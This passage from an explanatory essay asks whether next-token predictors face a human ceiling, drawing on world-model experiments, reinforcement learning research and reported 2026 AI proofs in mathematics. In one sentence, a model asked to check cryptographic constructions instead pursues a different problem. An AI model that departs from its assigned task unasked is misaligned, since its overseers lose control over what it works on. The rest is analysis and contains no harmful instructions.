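The evidence on the other side also comes from studying what models learn. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that near-perfect prediction of the next token can coexist with complete ignorance of the situation. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are hardly ever full.

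Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. They trained models on sequences of turns such as "north, east, north", each preceded by a starting point and a destination. Some models learned from the shortest routes and others from random routes. Nearly 100% of the models' next turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from a model's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

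Detours also made the shortest-path model much less reliable. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones, the share of its journeys that were valid fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The model trained on wandering still completed 97% of journeys when half the turns were replaced. The Othello models showed the same contrast. The one trained on random games passed the new tests, while one trained on real championship games had not learned that different openings can lead to the same position.

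*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and others, reports a similar result for planetary orbits. A model predicted orbits very accurately, but the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this to the difference between Kepler, who described the shape of orbits, and Newton, who explained them. It reports that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data, and argues that inductive biases, the assumptions built into a model's design and training, influence which kind of world model it learns.

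In September 2026, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) complicated the earlier taxi result. It reported a faithful map inside the model trained on random wandering, the same model that had produced the map with flyovers. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, the researchers could tell from the model's internal activity at least 90% of the time. They also replaced the activity pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for another one near the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then made the right move for the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted patterns for random intersections.

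The model went wrong because it lost track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long journeys unlike those in its training, the pattern for the true intersection grows weak. The pattern for a different intersection can then take over, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there but is illegal where the taxi really is. Vafa and colleagues had tried to rule out mere slips as the explanation by adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate, which produced a much better map than the model's. That test didn't cover this kind of mistake, because confusing one intersection with another is not a random error. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the true intersection after every move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

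They did not find a good map in the other taxi models, as their results show:

| Training routes | Intersections reliably identified | Streets recovered | Success with frequent hostile detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with noise | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random wandering | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

All three models learned by predicting the next token, so the data mattered far more than the training objective in determining whether a model acquired a map. A model trained only on efficient routes can do well without a map of most of the city, but one trained on every kind of wandering route needs that map. The results for Othello fit this explanation, which suggests that language models may have good internal models of some subjects and poor ones of others.

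A model can also have a representation and fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) describes open-weight models that picked up the structure of a new, artificial domain from their prompt and represented it internally, but struggled to apply it to the tasks that needed it. By contrast, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even small language models keep track of people and things in natural narratives better than human readers do.

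### What a silly mistake shows

Many people conclude that chatbots understand nothing because they have seen one fail at something easy. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy. The reasoning is that a model with some ability should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough, so if it fails at one, we should be less confident that it has the ability.

Teachers often reason this way. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect that the student memorised the answers. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion holds only if nothing else explains the failure equally well.

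Mistakes that seem to show a lack of understanding often have another explanation. Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct view of the letters inside them. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception. The mistake comes from the form of the model's input, so it is very little evidence about whether the model can count.

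Mistakes on the surgeon riddle are harder to excuse. In the original, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on the boy says, "He's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. People have given chatbots a version that says the surgeon is the boy's father, and some chatbots have still answered that the surgeon is his mother. Tokens can't explain this mistake, because the question states the relationship outright. The chatbots evidently matched the question to the familiar riddle and gave its usual answer.

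But people make the same kind of mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", even though they know the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance on a particular occasion, so they don't conclude that these people lack any knowledge of the Bible. The surgeon mistake shows that a model sometimes takes a shortcut. Repeated failures on altered questions that didn't resemble a famous riddle would be stronger evidence that it lacks understanding.

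The robustness argument is strongest when the pattern of failures matches a particular shallow method. For example, BERT's score dropped to chance when researchers identified the telltale words and balanced them out. With the taxi models, by contrast, researchers had to look inside to learn which model had a faithful map and which had hardly any, because failures on detours alone would not have shown this.

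Excusing every mistake as a lapse in performance would also be too generous. A model that has an ability but uses it inconsistently is unreliable, whatever the cause, and anyone who depends on it has to plan for mistakes.

### Competence without understanding

A chess engine beats every human player without understanding anything in Bender and Koller's sense. Its moves do not convey communicative intents, and nothing in it connects the pieces to anything outside the game. We could use a different definition, under which the engine understands chess because it represents the board and works out what will follow from each move. The Othello experiment shows that next-token prediction can produce at least the first of these, a representation of the board.

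To judge how dangerous a system is, it is more useful to ask whether it gets results, including in situations unlike its training, than whether it understands. The research on world models is directly relevant, because a system with a poor map that fails at the first detour is less able to carry out a complicated plan, harmful or otherwise. Evidence that current models are this fragile across most practical subjects would be a reason to worry less about them. The argument from form can't replace that evidence, since Bender and Koller themselves allow that accurate translation might not require understanding.

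Evidence of a world model also doesn't show that a system is dangerous. The Othello model tracks the board very well, but it learned to predict legal moves, not to win. And some harm comes from systems that do their job badly. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* recounts how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

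Suppose A had asked the octopus how to make a weapon to use against B, and the instructions had worked. B would be in just as much danger whether or not the octopus understood them.

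## Whether training on human text sets a human ceiling

Even if a chatbot can be competent without understanding anything, its competence could stop at the level of the people whose writing it learned from. There is a good argument for this third premise. Pretraining lowers the model's loss, which is lowest when its probabilities match how often people wrote each answer or phrase. Suppose students answered an algebra problem correctly 60% of the time, and their answers are the only text about it. The model with the lowest loss gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. A model that was almost certain of the right answer would have a higher loss, because it would give a tiny probability to what 40% of the students wrote. So pretraining favours a model that is wrong exactly as often as the people who wrote its training text over one that is right more often.

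Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Transcendence*. If several experts contributed equal shares of the training data and a model imitates the whole collection perfectly, its probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities. Its average score on a task is therefore the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. More data or a bigger network would not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit anything.

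The theorem is sound, but unlike chatbots, the model it describes learns only from answers people chose, gives each answer exactly as often as they do, and has no training after pretraining.

### Predicting a text and writing it

A lot of writing records things the author didn't have to work out. The results section of a scientific paper reports what the instruments measured, and a news story reports what happened that day. The author only has to observe the outcome, but a model predicting the passage would have to know in advance how the experiment or the day was going to turn out.

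*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky is one of the best-known people to warn that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. One of his examples is a list on the web in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list multiplied 89 by 97 and wrote down 8,633. A model that has read "8,633" and must predict what follows has to find the factors, which is harder than multiplying.

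*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease that none of them understands. They note that a patient farms bats and has a cough, and later that the patient has a fever.

Suppose half the patients with a cough go on to have a fever. A model that has learned only this gives "fever" a probability of 0.5, and its average loss on that prediction is 0.69 per case history. Now suppose that half the patients farm bats, and that 90% of the bat farmers get a fever but only 10% of the others do. A model that has learned this pattern has an average loss of 0.33. Training will push the model towards the pattern even if no doctor has noticed it.

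Yudkowsky also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' task is harder than being an actual human. Some readers disputed this in the comments. One pointed out that the task of being human has no human ceiling either, since a cleverer person would be better at predicting events and achieving goals. People face that task and still have only human intelligence, so we can't infer how good a system will become at a task from how difficult the task is. Even a commenter who expects language models to be a dead end accepted the narrower conclusion that pretraining keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

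Rewarding a model for an ability doesn't guarantee that the model will acquire it. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". If factoring is as hard as computer scientists generally assume, a language model will fail at such prompts once the numbers are large enough, however much its training rewards correct answers.

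### People against models at guessing the next token

Language models overtook people at predicting ordinary web text years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) paid 60 people to guess the next token of random passages, showing them the right token after each guess. Across 18,530 guesses, they averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text, and a model less than a thousandth of its size beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, as seven people who continued for roughly five hours scored between 26% and 32%.

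The comparison is a little unfair to people, who don't normally think in tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, though they could not tell how much of this came from removing awkward tokens rather than rare names, which models predict well. In a second experiment, people had to say how likely one token was compared with another, and they did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, partly because people are bad at stating probabilities.

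GPT-2 nevertheless wrote much less coherently than people do. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability over everything that somebody might have written next. Wide factual knowledge helps with prediction, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that it may explain why the models beat people at it. If so, the models could still be poor at planning. So a model trained on human text can predict it better than people do, but that ability did not make these early models superhuman writers.

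A model can also learn more than its output shows. Yudkowsky compares a language model to an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes and makes them when playing you. A base model that has learned the pattern of the new disease may still continue a confused doctor's letter in a confused way, because that is the likely continuation. To get output better than the training text, developers have to change how the model picks tokens or what the training rewards.

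### A chess player better than its teachers

Lowering the temperature is the simplest change. Suppose a model learns from two doctors, a lung specialist and a skin specialist, who choose among ten possible diagnoses for every patient. Each is always right in their own specialty and guesses at random outside it. If half the patients have lung problems and the other half skin problems, each doctor is right 55% of the time.

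A perfect imitator of the pair gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.55 and each of the nine wrong ones 0.05. If the program draws at random from those probabilities, the model is right 55% of the time, the same as either doctor, as the theorem requires. If the program always picks the most likely diagnosis, the model is right every time. The model has no new knowledge, but picking the most likely answer works like a vote in which the doctors' random errors cancel out.

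Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained separate models on games from the website Lichess by human players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained the moves as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at three levels of strength.

With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score more than 90% against them, so the model trained on the weakest players' games was far better than any of those players. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the models did not outperform the players whose games they were trained on.

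Most of the improvement came from a few positions where a weak player might blunder. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the good move is often still the most popular one. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were too uniform, and they found that moves in common positions did vary less in that collection than in the other two. A vote removes only mistakes that differ from person to person. If both doctors had learned the same wrong diagnosis from the same textbook, the model would give that diagnosis every time.

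They also warn against citing their result as evidence of a threat, because removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. That seems right, especially since 1500 is an amateur's rating. But the example of the two doctors shows that a model can combine specialties that no single person has mastered, and in that way be better than any one of the people whose writing it was trained on.

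### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond imitation because it rewards success, whether or not the output resembles human work. A proof that nobody would have written earns the same reward as one from a textbook if it passes the check. The game-playing program AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, without any human games, and became better than any human player.

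Language models first learn from human text, and researchers disagree about whether later reinforcement learning gives them new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what the base model could occasionally do. They test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Researchers therefore use pass@1 to measure how reliable a model is and pass@256 to measure how many problems it can solve even occasionally.

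Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models won when each had one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The results for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics problems that it had not trained on were typical:

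| Steps of reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of 30 competition problems, the base version of this model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained version solved. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 of the hardest problems that a base model had solved in one set and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success.

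They conclude that the base model sets the limit for current methods. Since a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, reinforcement learning mostly strengthens solutions that the base model can already find. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Its success rate on a single attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points, but its success rate within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

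Other researchers have found real gains. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained models for much longer on a wider range of tasks and reported that the trained models solved problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it was given. NVIDIA, whose researchers developed the method, later reported that the gains from further training levelled off.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025; a different Zhang and a different Yue) offers an explanation for the disagreement. The researchers pretrained small models on invented arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. More practice on problems of that length made the models more reliable but did not expand the range of problems they could solve within 128 attempts. Practice on problems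 with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, did expand that range, even for problems with 15 to 20 operations. When the practice problems were too hard, the gains disappeared.

On this account, Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because they used standard mathematics and programming problems that pretraining had already covered well. The experiment behind this account used tiny models and artificial problems, so it can't show what happens in a leading chatbot. But it suggests how a model might keep improving. As the model gets better, it can occasionally solve problems that used to be out of reach, and developers can train it on those next.

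Cai, Fang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real mathematics problems in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). They found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, showed it worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The worked solutions came from an outside teacher, so this is weaker evidence that a model can extend its abilities alone.

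*Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training models on pairs of problems, where the second problem needs the answer to the first, helped them solve chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. These figures are average accuracy, so they could reflect greater reliability as well as new skill.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit they describe is set by the base model, not by human ability. They stopped at 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts, depending on the test, and they acknowledge that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution to any problem. Whether a base model already had an ability is therefore a matter of degree, and a new proof would still be one that no person had found, even if training only drew it out of the base model.

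### Whether errors compound

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta, has a different reason to expect a limit. However good each token is, long answers should go wrong. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces the formula from LeCun's slides. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

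P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of an error-free output is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. A proof or a large program can be much longer than 1,000 tokens.

The slides state that the formula assumes independent errors, an assumption that greatly affects how many answers are correct. Suppose a model writes 1,000-token answers with an error rate of 1%, or an average of ten bad tokens each. If the bad tokens fall independently, almost every answer contains at least one. But if nine answers in ten are flawless and the tenth contains a hundred bad tokens, the error rate is the same and 90% of the answers are correct.

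The formula also assumes that the model never repairs its errors. If it repairs 99% of them, the effective error rate falls to 0.01%, and the chance of a correct answer at 1,000 tokens rises from 0.004% to about 90%. The chance still falls as the answer gets longer, and at 100,000 tokens it is below 0.01% again.

Outside checks can keep errors from compounding. Suppose a program of 10,000 tokens is split into a hundred equal parts, each with a reliable test. A model with a 1% error rate per token gets a part right 37% of the time, so it needs about 2.7 attempts per part and finishes after writing about 27,000 tokens. Without the tests, its chance of getting the whole program right would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but asks whether its assumptions fit systems that check their work. Software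 often comes with good tests, but a business plan does not, so compounding errors may remain a serious problem for long tasks like writing one.

Even a small base model sometimes corrects its mistakes. Yue and colleagues print an answer by Qwen2.5-7B to a problem about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model first got a negative number, wrote that this was impossible, and started again. Its second attempt ended with the equation 900 = 1924, which it also rejected. The third gave the correct answer, 73, although it contained two errors that cancelled out, each making a figure 100 too low.

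*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* argues that training itself causes a deeper problem than the errors that build up as a model writes. In pretraining, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text. If that text describes the way out of a maze, the first few turns often make the next one obvious, so the model can get most tokens right without learning to plan the route. It can then fail at the first turn when it has to find its own way. Reinforcement learning avoids this particular problem because the model has to write the whole route itself.

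### A proof about long texts

Cao and Vempala's main result counters the claim that next-token training must lead to incoherent long texts. It concerns detectors, which are programs that classify a passage of k tokens as training text or model output. If a detector does better than chance, one can use it to improve the model by making the passages it attributes to the model less likely. Cao and Vempala prove that this lowers the next-token loss by at least a²/4k, where a is the detector's advantage over chance. So once a slightly larger network can't lower the loss by that much, no detector of that kind has an advantage of a or more. The network size needed depends on k but not on the length of the whole document.

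The proof rests on strong assumptions. It covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers that most chatbots use, limits the size of the detector, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, which real training may not do. The required precision is extreme, since a²/4k is only 0.000025 for a detector with an advantage of 0.1 on passages of 100 tokens. The bound on computing time also grows faster than exponentially with k.

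The result shows that training on single tokens can in principle produce coherent long passages, but not that any particular chatbot writes them. It doesn't support the idea that models can outdo people, because a model whose output no detector can tell from its training text has matched that text, including its mistakes.

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun still regards language models as a dead end. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at a new company, AMI Labs. In October 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he was as dismissive as ever of the danger.

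In Seoul later that month, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said today's systems are not clever enough to control humanity (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). He also said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, whereas the NYU slides had called the models uncontrollable. He repeated a version of the ceiling argument, saying that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

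Those large exceptions are also the subjects in which a program can most easily check answers. In most other subjects, the reward estimates what human judges prefer, so training doesn't reward merits the judges can't see. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, so this limit is higher than the one set by imitation, but nobody knows by how much.

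## How far current systems exceed people, and where they fall short

If training on human text limited language models to human ability, no language model would do anything that the best people could not. We can now test that prediction against what AI systems have done, though the result depends partly on what counts as superhuman.

A system is superhuman at a task if it does that task better than the best people. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at long division for half a century, so the label alone is no cause for alarm. A system can be superhuman at many tasks and still fail at others that a child finds easy. Most of the warnings are about a generally superhuman system, which would beat the best people at proving theorems and also at running a company and winning over a hostile committee.

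Many impressive results don't meet even the narrowest of these definitions. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat the best one. A system that finishes a day's expert work in ten minutes has a large advantage in speed, but the expert could have reached the same answer. Famous open problems are a clearer test, because some of the best people have already tried and failed to solve them.

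### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations, used in aircraft design and weather forecasting, describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians could not say whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a singularity can develop when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

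OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff began work on the problem after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They gave some groups of AI agents the versions that ask for a proof, and other groups the versions that ask for a disproof. All the agents ran on an unreleased model. Staff also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of them, the corresponding question for fluids without viscosity, which obey the Euler equations.

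After that success, staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used the company's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful findings and share them between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to turn the proof into a form a computer could check.

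People chose the target, decided when to concentrate on it and kept the groups informed, while the mathematics in the later prompts came from the agents' own results. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of continuous work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The result therefore doesn't show that a single copy of the model is a better mathematician than the best person.

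Credit is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, the latter at Anthropic, had been working together on related equations. According to Live Science (September 2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work before its release. The company thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. If Buckmaster is right, people contributed more than OpenAI's account suggests, but the agents still had no published proof to copy.

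OpenAI's proof includes an outside force, so what it solved is debatable. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that a singularity can develop without an outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says they used AI heavily and followed a route that mathematicians had expected might work. That route is to start with a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close by.

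### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns how accurately we can predict the number of primes up to a given size. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve it, although the attempt produced a different new result.

Alpöge's 17-million-line proof exists only in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.) Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the proof establishes the standard statement of the hypothesis, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement would not be enough. Dozens of people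 compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how the two contributed. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified "toy" setting, and guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". One step of the argument links many copies of a standard construction into a chain. Claude proposed making the number of links the square root of the number of terms in the sum being studied, so a sum over a million numbers would need a thousand links. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

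Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that nobody could have got it by typing "Solve Riemann". Alpöge's account supports Marcus on the importance of expert guidance. It fits less well with his statement that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques, since Alpöge describes new ideas both in the toy setting and in what Claude added.

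People can't yet learn much from the proof. A written version is about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), and Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. Marcus repeats Alpöge's earlier figure of more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore reports that Alpöge later called it a joke. Mathematicians value proofs largely for the understanding they bring, and by that standard a good human author would have done far better.

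### An algorithm from a session with no human input

Marcus's point about guidance doesn't apply to a result from October. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of *n* points, and its textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. Theorists had long assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and they used those assumptions as evidence that many other problems were hard too.

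*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Even these small reductions refute both assumptions, which were that the exponents could not be lowered at all. The practical value is negligible for now, because the saving for a list of a million numbers is about 1%, ignoring constant factors.

Claude found the central algorithm while an Anthropic employee was using an internal model to study open problems in cryptography. The employee had asked it to check and improve some constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for every case. Nobody intervened during the session, which produced 16 million tokens, about one eight-thousandth of what OpenAI's agents wrote while solving Navier–Stokes.

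The algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. It needs only some entries of the answer, so it skips operations that contribute only to the other entries. A critic could fairly call this a recombination of known ideas, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams, both experts on matrix multiplication, had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed.

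People still did a good deal of the work behind the published result. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm. They also used links between problems that theorists had spent decades proving, mostly to show that a problem was hard because a fast method for it would also solve 3SUM or shortest paths quickly. Once a fast method existed, the same links produced faster algorithms for a family of problems.

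### Test scores and remaining failures

Standard tests are becoming less informative about the leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists scores of 98% on the top tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Scores this close to the maximum can't show how much further the model's abilities go, or whether they carry over to harder work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's test of the same model on 226 challenges based on real computer systems. The model solved 86 (38%), compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

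The mathematical record also includes failures. OpenAI tried its agents on every Millennium problem that was still open, and published a solution to only one. Staff moved agents off the others once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so those problems were not a fair test. The 3SUM result also did not extend to related problems. For example, the best method Alman and Vassilevska Williams know of for deciding whether any three of *n* points in a plane lie on a line still takes about *n*² steps.

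Readable explanations have lagged behind the proofs. Alpöge and others released three AI-assisted results on November 20, and Tao ranks them by how far people have digested them. The proof about the Euler equations is readable. The Navier–Stokes paper is technically readable, but someone still has to turn it into a professionally written proof. The Riemann proof is available only as code.

Claude's judgement about AI progress was also poor. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude gave an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its biggest mistake was missing that the question itself was a hint that somebody might already have succeeded. Human forecasters did badly too. A week before the announcement, they still expected a proof around 2035. So the episode doesn't show that Claude's judgement is worse than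 people's, or that it is superhuman.

Marcus argues that current AI is still not trustworthy enough for many business applications, nor profitable enough to justify the investment in it. Marcus also points out that the Riemann proof hardly moved the price of Anthropic's stock. A generally superhuman system would be worth a great deal to almost any business, so investors evidently did not take the proof as a sign that one had arrived. But a stock price is weak evidence about what a model can do, because a company can't sell a proof of an old conjecture.

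### Why the gains cluster where answers can be checked

AI systems have most clearly outperformed human experts in mathematics and algorithms, where answers can be verified. This is partly because reinforcement learning works best when a program can score the answers. Verification also helps after training. A model may solve a hard problem only a handful of times in thousands of attempts, and its users need a reliable checker to pick out a correct solution.

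Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Alpöge had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which are rules that use polynomials to send each point in space to a point. It says that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a number that measures how the map stretches space, has the same nonzero value everywhere, then the map never sends two points to the same place. Alpöge's map has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place. Nobody had found a counterexample in 87 years, but anyone who knows some algebra can check this one.

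The pattern also reflects what we can notice. We can recognize a superhuman proof as soon as a computer verifies it, but superhuman advice on a marriage or foreign policy might look much like good advice, even years later. In such fields, the lack of proven superiority is therefore weaker evidence than in mathematics that AI can't exceed people. It also gives no grounds for claiming that AI already has.

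Marcus thinks the Riemann proof can tell us only so much about AI because checking was so important. Medicine, biology and business have no equivalent of Lean and Mathlib, with their more than two million lines of mathematics contributed by hundreds of people or more. This is a serious objection to predicting that AI will cure cancer because it proved a theorem about primes. But Lean was more important for trusting some of these results than for finding them. OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes before the 17 hours of work on the Lean version, and Anthropic checked the 3SUM result in Lean only after Alman and Vassilevska Williams finished their paper.

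Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, draws the opposite lesson from the same pattern. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He and Marcus agree that testing matters but disagree about how much valuable or dangerous work can be tested. Contract negotiation is hard to test, but software, computer chips and break-ins to computer systems are much easier, so testable work extends well beyond mathematics. Biology falls in between, because experiments give reliable results but can take months.

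*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Marcus compares the Riemann proof to the same match, but argues that Deep Blue's victory did not generalise to much outside chess. Current systems, however, are less specialised than Deep Blue, which was a chess machine. GPT-6 Astra put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and also solved dozens of Irregular's hacking challenges, and the model that found the 3SUM algorithm was supposed to be working on cryptography.

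### What is left of the human ceiling

The third premise is false as a claim about current AI systems. Systems that learned from human text and write one token at a time have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and one found a faster algorithm where specialists had tried similar ideas and failed. Pretraining alone may never have achieved this. These results don't test that possibility, because developers working on problems like the Riemann hypothesis train the models further, give them tools, and sometimes run thousands of copies or pair them with an expert. But the warnings are about whatever companies build, so a limit on base models alone would offer little reassurance.

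Nobody has yet shown that any system beats the best people at nearly all mental tasks. The strongest evidence that any system does better than people covers a modest number of problems in mathematics and algorithms, all with checkable answers.

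## Whether a next-token predictor can be an agent

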